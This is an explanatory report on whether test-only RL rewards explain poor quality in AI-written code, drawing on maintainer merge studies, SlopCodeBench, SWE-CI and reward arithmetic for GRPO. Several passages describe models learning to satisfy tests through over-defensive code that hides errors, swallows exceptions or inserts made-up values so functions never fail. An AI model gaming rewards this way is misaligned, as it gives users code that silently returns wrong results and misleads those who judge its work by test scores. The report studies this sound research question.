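# Does training reward design explain low code quality in AI-generated code?

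## What are code quality, training rewards and benchmarks?

AI coding models are language models that write and edit computer programs. Developers mostly judge them by running tests on the code they write. Each test gives a program an input and compares its output with the expected answer. Tests measure functional correctness, which is whether a program does what somebody asked for. Code quality means the properties of working code that tests do not capture, such as how easy it is to change, how well it resists attack and how fast it runs.

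Before the maintainers of a software project merge a change, that is, accept it into their codebase, they care about both whether it passes tests and the quality of its code. Code can pass its tests and still be low quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code, concludes that passing tests is weak evidence of whether code is readable, efficient or secure. One explanation for low quality in AI-written code is the way the models are trained. Developers train them partly with a reward, a number that scores the model's output, and for code that number often depends on tests alone.

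### What counts as quality

The standard vocabulary for software quality comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Functional suitability includes functional correctness, the capability to give intended users accurate results, so correctness is strictly a part of quality. Most research on AI-written code uses "quality" more narrowly, for properties other than whether the program works. Kadam keeps four of the nine characteristics, treats correctness as a control, and asks how techniques affect the other three: maintainability, efficiency and security. Most of the other five are hard to measure on a single function or repository (the folder of files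 that makes up a project).

Maintainability is, in paraphrase of the standard's definition as reproduced by the software quality reference site arc42, how well and how easily the people responsible for a product can change it. In source code, it shows in naming, structure, complexity, documentation and the absence of "code smells", patterns that experienced programmers associate with later problems. Security covers protecting data from unauthorized people and defending against attack. Efficiency concerns the time and resources a program uses. A program can return the right answer and still be inefficient, for example if it takes an hour to do a job that needs a minute.

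Tests detect little of this, as the invented example below shows. Both functions compute the price of posting a parcel. The base price depends on the country and covers the first two kilograms, and each further kilogram costs 1.50.

```python
def shipping_branches(country, weight):
    if country == "UK":
        if weight <= 2:
            return 4
        else:
            return 4 + (weight - 2) * 1.5
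    elif country == "FR":
        if weight <= 2:
            return 9
        else:
            return 9 + (weight - 2) * 1.5
    elif country == "US":
        if weight <= 2:
            return 15
        else:
            return 15 + (weight - 2) * 1.5
```

```python
BASE_PRICE = {"UK": 4, "FR": 9, "US": 15}
INCLUDED_KG = 2
PRICE_PER_EXTRA_KG = 1.5

def shipping_table(country, weight):
    extra_kg = max(0, weight - INCLUDED_KG)
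    return BASE_PRICE[country] + extra_kg * PRICE_PER_EXTRA_KG
```

A five-kilogram parcel to a British address costs 8.50 in both versions, and the two will either both pass or both fail any set of tests that covers only the three countries. If the carrier raises its rate per kilogram, a programmer edits one line in `shipping_table` but has to find three copies of the same number in `shipping_branches`, and missing one leaves a wrong price for one country. Adding a fourth country takes one new entry in `shipping_table` but five more lines in `shipping_branches`. For an unknown country, which those tests don't cover, `shipping_table` stops with an error, while `shipping_branches` silently returns nothing.

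Real differences are often smaller. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) includes two functions by trained models that each add up the entries at Fibonacci positions in a list. One imports a mathematics module it never uses and checks for out-of-range positions that its loop has already excluded. The other does neither, and it states the types of its input and output. A reviewer would probably accept either function once. But over thousands of functions such unnecessary code accumulates, and every later reader has to work out whether it matters.

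### How developers train a coding model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. *CodeBoost* (2025), a paper on training code models, lists web pages, articles and code among the usual material. Pretraining rewards the model for closely predicting whatever programmers wrote, so the model learns both careful and careless code.

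The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model instructions paired with full answers. The model still learns by imitation, but from a smaller and better-chosen set of examples. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, calls this "learning from examples" and contrasts it with reinforcement learning (RL), which it calls "learning from outcomes". In RL, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes it more likely to produce those that earn more reward.

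One source of reward is human preference. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the coding model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In principle, this reward can reflect a good deal about code quality if the people comparing the answers read the code. But preferences are subjective and slow to collect. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that code has an advantage here because a computer can run it and check the result.

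That check is the basis of the last kind of training, RL with a test-based reward. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers supply a task together with a set of tests.
2. The model writes one or more solutions.
3. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do no harm, runs each solution against the tests.
4. Solutions that pass earn a higher reward than solutions that fail.
5. An update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes solutions like the successful ones more likely.

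In GRPO, a common version of this method, the model writes several solutions to the same task, and the update depends on how each solution's score compares with the group's average. Tests have practical drawbacks even as a measure of correctness. *SLMFix* (2025), a paper on repairing code in specialised languages, describes test suites as expensive to build and prone to error. For this reason, some researchers train on compiler messages instead.

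RL rewards can measure more than whether code passes tests. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) sort the rewards in more than 50 papers by source: tools such as compilers and tests, similarity to a reference answer, or a learned evaluator such as a preference model. For writing programs from a description, they recommend using tests as the foundation wherever tests exist, reserving preferences for secondary goals and, where possible, applying them only to code that already works. They call reward design hard because software has several goals at once, while RL needs a single number. Developers who want to reward quality can add a quality term to the reward, so that the reward scores the code itself as well as its results. They then have to decide how to measure quality and how much weight to give it relative to correctness.

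### How a benchmark differs from a reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run a finished model on it and publish the score without changing the model. Rewards change the model during training.

Two scores recur in coding. Benchmarks of short functions, such as HumanEval, report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the hidden tests. If a model writes n solutions and c of them pass, the usual estimate is

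pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen solutions fail. With ten solutions of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is about 0.53. Benchmarks built from whole repositories, such as SWE-bench, report a resolve rate instead: the share of tasks in which the model's change makes the previously failing tests pass without breaking the others. Both scores inherit the faults of their tests. According to Kadam, a project called EvalPlus multiplied HumanEval's tests by 80, which cut some models' pass@k by more than a quarter and changed the ranking.

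The same kind of test can serve as a benchmark and as a reward. Take a real bug report and the tests that the project's own fix made pass. A researcher can give the report to a released model and record the test results as a benchmark score, while a developer can give it to a model in training and use the results as a reward to update the model. Masud and colleagues list SWE-bench as the standard benchmark for repairing reported bugs, and several training systems in their survey, including SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, take their reward from repository tests of this kind. A properly run project uses different tasks for training and evaluation, but the definition of success is the same. A team can therefore train and evaluate a model on tests without ever measuring code quality.

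Benchmarks that do measure code quality differ in whether their prompts mention it. Kadam notes that two of them, RACE and NoFunEval, state the quality requirement in the prompt, such as readability. Their scores measure how well a model follows such an instruction. CWEval, a security benchmark, deliberately leaves security hints out of its prompts, so it comes closer to measuring a model's default behaviour, which is how it writes code when the request doesn't mention quality. Default behaviour matters more for most users, since few people remember to ask for maintainable code when they request a function.

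### How researchers measure quality

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to observe how maintenance goes. A draft companion standard on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026) includes a measure close to this, which compares how long modifications took with how long they were expected to take. This result is only available weeks or years after the code is written, which is too late for a benchmark and far too late for a training reward. Researchers therefore use proxies that they can measure sooner.

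Static analyzers measure code quality with the least computation. They inspect code without running it and report likely defects. For Python, Pylint finds missing documentation and functions with too many inputs, Radon measures complexity, Bandit looks for security risks such as weak encryption, and Mypy checks that data types match. Robeyns and Aitchison combined these and other tools into one score, which takes well under a second per solution to compute. But analyzers disagree. In a comparison that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of AI-written programs as insecure, while another analyzer, CodeQL, flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the same programs.

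Cognitive complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, is a formula for how hard code is to follow. It adds points each time the code departs from running straight through, and more points when one such break is inside another. `shipping_branches` gets points for every branch and extra points for each weight check inside a country check, while `shipping_table` scores zero. The measure has better support than most. A meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets found that it correlates with how long people take to understand code and how understandable they find it, but results were mixed on whether it correlates with how correctly they understand it.

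Formulas of this kind ignore names and comments, which can make code easier or harder to understand. An LLM judge, a language model that grades code against written criteria, can take them into account across thousands of programs. But every judge in one study that Kadam reviews changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments.

A rubric makes the grading more explicit. It is a list of weighted criteria that can be tailored to the task, for example by requiring that a change reuse the project's existing date functions instead of adding new ones. FrontierCode, a recent benchmark, combines a rubric for code quality with functional requirements that a solution has to meet. However, somebody has to write the criteria, and anything they don't foresee goes ungraded. A rubric also needs a grader, often an LLM judge.

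Human review remains the reference standard for all of these. Developers notice problems that would keep code out of production but that no benchmark metric records. But their time is expensive, and training requires far more judgments than a team of reviewers could make, so they check only a sample.

Researchers can test efficiency and security by running the program. To test efficiency, they can count the processor instructions it executes, a figure that barely varies between runs. To test security, they can attack the program with a known exploit. Maintainability has no equally quick test, so a reward for it relies more on indirect measures.

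### What it means for rewards to explain low quality

The claim that rewards explain low code quality means that the same model would write better code by default if it were rewarded differently. To test this, researchers could copy a model just before RL begins and train one copy with a test-based reward and the other with a reward that includes a quality term, on the same tasks and for equally long. They would then ask both models for ordinary programs, without mentioning quality, and compare the programs that work. Robeyns and Aitchison ran a small experiment with nearly this design, including a control model whose reward lacked the quality term.

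In this comparison, the better code has to work as often as before, because even a program that does nothing can be short, tidy and secure. The measure of quality should also differ from the one in the reward, because a model can learn to score well on a particular analyzer without writing code that is easier to maintain. If a model writes good code when asked, that shows it can do so, which is relevant evidence but does not settle why it writes otherwise by default.

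The claim can be true even if training on tests did not make the code worse than it was after pretraining. A model may have learned poor habits from code in its pretraining data, and a better reward might remove them. Evidence against the claim would be a model whose default code stays poor however developers reward it. That could happen because the model lacks the ability (a capability limit), or because good code in a given project depends on conventions and plans that nobody included in the request.

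## How poor is AI-written code that passes its tests?

The most direct evidence comes from maintainers, who decide what enters a codebase. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source Python projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a codebase) for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

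The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attempted 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked for unfair tests. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They could not run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. This slightly biases the results in the models' favor.

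Most of the 296 changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks. Valid work had failed the tests on only one of those tasks.

### How maintainers judged the changes

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these changes and rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about small fixes. METR then divided every model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

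After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would merge its change on about 23%.

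The human baseline is the least certain part of this calculation. It rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points. The gap also appears in every project, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may reflect a strict maintainer as much as worse code.

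METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

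Poor quality accounts for only part of the gap. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are functional failures that the tests missed, and better tests would catch some of them without measuring quality. The mix of reasons also differs between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

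METR does not claim that the models are fundamentally unable to write mergeable code, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks also left little room for bad design, since the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. On harder tasks, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a best score at launch of only 13.4% under its rubric for the 50 most difficult.

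### Whether merge rates rose with newer models

The five models came out over a little more than a year, so METR could also look for a trend. Merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge scores rose faster than test scores.

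A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes much further and argues from the same merge rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author fitted three descriptions to part of the data and measured how well each predicted the rest: a gently rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. The constant had the lowest squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129).

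This supports the claim that METR's data do not demonstrate a rise in merge rates during 2025, but it is poor evidence that there was no rise. With so few models, the estimated slope of a line is noisy, so the line can easily predict worse than a constant even when the true rate is rising. A constant rate would also mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR saw a large increase between those two. A method that misses a large increase would probably miss a moderate one too.

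Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also objected that METR's sequence mixes flagship models with smaller ones, which blurs any trend, and that it stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, before what many developers describe as a noticeable jump. The post's author concedes that newer models may be better but points out that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. So the gap between test results and merge decisions is well established for models up to late 2025, but it is unclear whether that gap is growing or shrinking.

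### What happens when agents extend their own code

A maintainer who reviews one small change can't see what a codebase looks like after many of them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to code over many changes by coding agents, which are models with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The figures below are for version 1.0 of the benchmark, the latest, which has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints.

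At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote for the previous one. It sees neither the tests nor its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then adds support for JavaScript and C++, later adds searches based on code structure, and finally adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

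Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and for simple code equals one plus the number of branches. `shipping_branches` from the parcel example has a CC of 7, and two more countries in the same style would bring it to 11. `shipping_table` stays at 1 however many countries it covers. Each function then gets a mass that also reflects its length:

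mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and ten 16-line functions with a CC of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 8 each, so erosion is 200/280, or about 0.71.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines in the program. A typical pattern is creating a variable only to use it once.

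Fifteen models worked through the problems with a prompt that asked only for a working solution. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
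| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

A step is a checkpoint for the agents and a sampled commit for the repositories. A checkpoint always adds a substantial feature and a commit may not, so the comparison of averages is more reliable than the comparison of growth. Human code gets more verbose over time almost as often as agent code does, though by much less. Hobby projects with under 100 GitHub stars have about the same averages as major frameworks.

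There are reasons to discount the verbosity gap somewhat. Orlanski and colleagues based their patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents produce, so the measure is better at finding agents' bad habits than people's. It also counts some deliberate choices as verbose. The widely used library `transformers` scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each type of model.

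A larger problem is that most of this code doesn't fully work. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem without a failure. The quality figures cover all the code, so they don't isolate the quality of code that passes its tests. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with how much that checkpoint cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost better (0.50). So within three to eight checkpoints, agents could mostly cope with the disorder they had made. These results don't show whether a person could, or whether an agent still could after fifty checkpoints.

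Newer models still have higher erosion than the human average. On Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, erosion for the models added since the paper ranges from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-6 Astra has the highest share of fully passed checkpoints, at 16.3%. The leaderboard does not list the prompt used for each run, and the prompt affects results a good deal.

### Whether instructions stop the decline

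Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. In one, they listed habits to avoid, including heavy nesting, trivial wrappers, unnecessary checks and very large functions. In the other, they told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

The list of habits in the prompt had a large effect on the averages. For GPT 5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, which is close to it. Some of the improvement in verbosity may be limited to the patterns the prompt names, because the verbosity measure counts several of them.

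The prompts mostly improved the code's starting quality. Quality still fell by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the list of habits finished with better code than it started with. An instruction seems to change how a model writes a new program more than how it adds features to an existing one. The prompts also lowered pass rates. With the list of habits, the share of checkpoints that GPT 5.5 fully passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models, the average drop was 2.4 points with that prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt, and the two prompts raised costs by about 12%.

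Much of the poor quality in this benchmark therefore comes from default behaviour, which a sentence or two in the prompt can change. The steady decline is harder to explain this way.

### Whether agents can keep a codebase working

If poor structure makes code harder to change, agents should run into problems as they keep changing it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for those problems directly, using a benchmark of 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from a real past version of a project, and the target is a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

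One agent, the Architect, checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements in ordinary language. A second agent, the Programmer, implements them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so the Programmer has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

After each round, the benchmark counts the passing tests. Let n₀ be the number that passed at the start, n* the number that pass in the real later version, and n the number that pass now. The score for the round is

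a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and
a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

A score of 1 means that the agents have caught up with the real project, and −1 means they have broken everything that used to work. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more, which is meant to reward agents whose early work helps in later rounds. For example, one pair of agents might score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2, the first pair gets 0.46 and the second 0.59.

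Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from eight providers. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the models released in 2026 made the largest gains. But most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

SWE-CI's results are weaker evidence about code quality than the benchmark's stated aim suggests. EvoScore is based only on test counts, not on the code itself. An agent can break a test because its earlier code was messy, but also because it misunderstood a requirement or didn't look at the right file. The benchmark also has no human team for comparison, and human developers cause regressions too. SWE-CI does establish that a high score on single fixes is weak evidence of reliability over months of changes.

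### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

AI-written code might be better in real projects than in benchmarks, because developers can reject or rewrite what the agent produces. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users add to a project, and most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

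Projects that adopt an AI tool may be growing faster than others anyway. He and colleagues therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had a similar history but showed no sign of Cursor. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters over the same months after adoption. The result is the effect of adoption if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. They had done so in the months before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

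After adoption, warnings from the static analyzer SonarQube rose by 30.3% and total cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Developers also added 28.6% more code per month on average, but nearly all of that gain came in the first two months. The number of commits did not change significantly over the whole period.

More code brings more warnings and more complexity, even if each line is as good as before. The study's second model accounts for the growth of the codebase. In that model, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is a better estimate of how much worse the code itself became, and it is much smaller than the headline figure. The total also matters to maintainers, because they have to read all of the code.

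The effects were stronger in projects where Cursor users had made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them. But the study has clear limits. A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much they used it or with which model. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company with mandatory code review might see a different result. The models available then were also much weaker than today's.

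He et al. suggest that training may put passing tests ahead of readability, which could explain the extra complexity. They can't test this with their data because they knew nothing about how the models used in any of the projects were trained.

### Which defects recur

The studies so far show that quality is low on average, but they don't show where the weak points are. To find them, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed 21 small C++ codebases in *Needle in the Repo*. Each comes with a request that a programmer can meet cleanly or with a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a second hidden check looks for signs of the shortcut. For example, one request is to let users type a filter such as `status=open`. The codebase already has functions that validate filters, and the second check looks for new code that duplicates them.

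Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, some with agent tools and some without, in 483 attempts. On average, 36.2% of attempts passed both the tests and the structure check. Another 13.3% (64 attempts) worked correctly but had the wrong structure, so roughly 27% of the working solutions were structurally poor by this standard. Most of the unsuccessful attempts failed their tests.

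Some of the structural verdicts are disputable. In one task, the agent has to extend a function `add` to four types of number in successive steps. The approved solution is a single generic definition, but 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate one-line definition for each type. Many reviewers would accept separate definitions for only four types. If all 17 versions passed their tests, as Zhu and colleagues imply, this one task accounts for more than a quarter of the 64 cases.

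Models did worst at avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules (4.3% success) and keeping separate jobs in separate components (15.2%). They succeeded on 53.5% of tasks that needed a single change but only 20.6% of those that took several steps. Agent tools raised the average success rate from 28.2% to 45.0%, but architectural failures remained. These rates include attempts that failed the ordinary tests, so they show which tasks are hard but not exactly how often working code has each defect.

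Code from SlopCodeBench has the same weakness, because agents tend to add new logic to an existing function instead of dividing the work. The average number of high-complexity functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7 between the first and last checkpoints. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It first used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the end it read them by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options with no shared helper function.

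Repetition of this kind is common. In SlopCodeBench, the density of duplicated structure nearly doubled over the course of a problem, while the density of small wasteful patterns, which were present from the start, hardly changed (up 0.3%).

Long copied passages seem to be less common. In the Cursor projects, the share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which He and colleagues could not distinguish from no change. SonarQube usually counts a passage as duplicated only if it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would probably miss many short repetitions like the seven pairs of branches. None of these studies counts security defects separately, though SonarQube includes them in its total.

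## How could a reward for passing tests lead to poor code?

The case against test-based rewards starts with programmers noticing that, as models improved, AI-generated code worked more often but became harder to read. One programmer illustrated this with a standard exercise, a function that finds the distance from each point in a network to the nearest of several starting points. In the style of the original GPT-4, the function takes about a dozen lines and its intent is clear, but it crashes because the last line uses an undefined variable. In the style of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3, two leading models of early 2025, it takes about 50 lines and almost certainly works.

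Much of the extra length is checks. The longer function skips any starting point outside the network, so a caller who mistypes a number gets a wrong answer instead of an error. It also has a branch to handle finding a shorter route to a point it has already visited. That branch can never run, because this kind of search always reaches a point by a shortest route first. The two functions illustrate a style, which helps explain the complaint but doesn't prove it.

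The proposed explanation is that the two generations of models learned from different feedback. GPT-4 learned to imitate human-written code and then to please human raters, who could tell whether an answer was readable. Later models had to write code that worked on the first attempt. In that kind of training, a model loses the whole reward if its elegant function has a bug, but loses little or nothing for adding an unnecessary check.

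Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint on X that October. He wrote that he didn't know what labs were doing to models during RL, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". An exception is an error that stops a program unless other code catches it, and Karpathy considers exceptions a normal part of healthy development. One user replied that models insert made-up values so that a function never fails.

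Karpathy was guessing about the cause, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month he pointed to a different one. While he was building a small chatbot project, models kept adding exception-handling code he didn't need. He thought they had memorized too many typical ways of doing things from the internet and kept making his project more like production software. That would make pretraining at least partly responsible.

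When Cognition announced its coding model SWE-1.5, it argued that models have no incentive to write high-quality code when they are rewarded only for verifiable correctness, such as passing unit tests. It said the results include verbose code and excessive exception handling. Cognition has experience with this kind of training, but it was also promoting its own model against those of larger laboratories.

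The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a test-based reward fails to improve code quality, so bad habits from pretraining survive. The second is that the reward makes quality worse, because some bad habits help code pass tests. The arithmetic of GRPO largely establishes that tests alone don't directly reward quality.

### What a test-based reward cannot distinguish

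In GRPO, a number called the advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards an answer or away from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a task, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If five pass, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing solution gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484, or about +0.77, and each failing one gets about −1.29. All five passing solutions get +0.77 even if two look like `shipping_table` and three look like `shipping_branches`.

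| Solutions that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing solution | Advantage of each failing solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

When all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if some solutions are much better written than others. This happens more often as models improve. If a model solves a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, all eight pass in 43% of groups. Training with this reward therefore has the least effect on tasks the model already solves reliably, where quality is the main thing left to improve.

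The advantage also applies equally to every token of a solution, so an unused import in a passing program gets the same credit as the line that solved the problem. Karpathy, who called this "sucking supervision through a straw", told Patel that RL makes every step of an attempt that reached the right answer more likely, including the wrong turns.

On its own, this adds noise to training but doesn't favor bloated code. Unused imports also occur in failing programs, and training on those programs makes the imports less likely. A bad habit becomes more common this way only if it occurs more often in programs that pass than in programs that fail.

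### Why defensive code can earn more reward

The invented function below is a defensive version of `shipping_table` from the parcel example, and uses the same prices.

```python
def shipping_defensive(country, weight):
    try:
        if country is None or weight is None:
            return 0
        extra_kg = max(0, float(weight) - INCLUDED_KG)
        return BASE_PRICE.get(country, 0) + extra_kg * PRICE_PER_EXTRA_KG
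    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The two functions return the same result on ordinary inputs. But suppose one hidden test supplies the weight as the text "5" instead of the number 5. `shipping_table` crashes, while `shipping_defensive` converts the text and returns the correct 8.50. Over many tasks, differences like this could give defensive code a slightly higher pass rate.

The problem appears outside the tests. If a clerk types "Uk" instead of "UK", `shipping_defensive` finds no base price, uses zero, and charges 4.50 for a parcel that should cost 8.50. `shipping_table` would have stopped with an error, and somebody would have fixed the typo.

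Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clean code passes 90% of the time and over-defensive code 93%. The average reward is then 0.90 for clean code and 0.93 for defensive code, so training gradually shifts the model towards defensive code. Within one group of eight, luck matters much more than this difference, but training involves a great many groups, and the difference always favors defensive code.

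A quality term can reverse this. One simple form is

reward = pass × (1 + λ × quality)

where pass is 1 or 0, quality is a score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight that developers give to quality. Suppose clean code scores 0.8 for quality and defensive code 0.4. The average rewards are

clean: 0.90 × (1 + 0.8λ) = 0.90 + 0.720λ

defensive: 0.93 × (1 + 0.4λ) = 0.93 + 0.372λ

Clean code earns a higher reward when 0.348λ exceeds 0.03, or when λ is above about 0.086. A small weight on quality is therefore enough in this example, but the result depends heavily on how well the score separates good code from bad. If a crude analyzer scored the two styles 0.62 and 0.58, λ would have to exceed 1.6.

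Because the formula multiplies by pass, code that fails the tests gets no reward, however tidy it is. Masud and colleagues warn that when developers add the scores together instead, a high score on a secondary measure can compensate for failed tests.

The threshold of 0.086 is based on average rewards, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which complicates the comparison. Suppose all eight solutions pass, four clean and four defensive. The clean ones then get an advantage of +1 and the defensive ones −1 for any λ above zero, even 0.001. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying effect as a bias because it gives extra weight to tasks with nearly equal rewards. It could help code quality, since a small quality term could still teach the model something on tasks it has mastered, but it would equally magnify meaningless differences between two good solutions.

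How much of an advantage defensive code has depends on the tests. A thorough test suite checks that a function raises an error when it gets bad input, and code that hides the error fails those checks. One reply to Karpathy argued that exceptions are the easiest thing to test. Better tests could remove some of the incentive for defensive code, even if the reward doesn't measure quality. They would do much less about duplicated logic or a 240-line function, because code with those problems can still pass every test.

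### Why later maintenance does not affect the reward

Programmers who replied to the comparison of GPT-4 with newer models suggested a simpler cause, which is that models never have to maintain their own code during training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most RL for language models had been limited to single-turn tasks, such as writing a program in one go. The episode (one attempt, from the task to the reward) ends when the tests have run. `shipping_branches` takes more work than `shipping_table` only when the carrier changes its prices, which never happens during such an episode.

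A model trained as an agent can run its code and correct errors, so it has less reason to guard against every possible failure in its first draft. But the reward still usually depends on the final state of the code. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, a paper on training software agents, describes the typical signal as a final check, such as whether all unit tests pass, which gives little guidance about the steps in between.

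Developers could instead train models on long sequences of tasks in which each change builds on the model's own earlier code. One of the replies predicted that code would then become very clean, but would later drift towards patterns that suit groups of agents working together, which people may not find readable.

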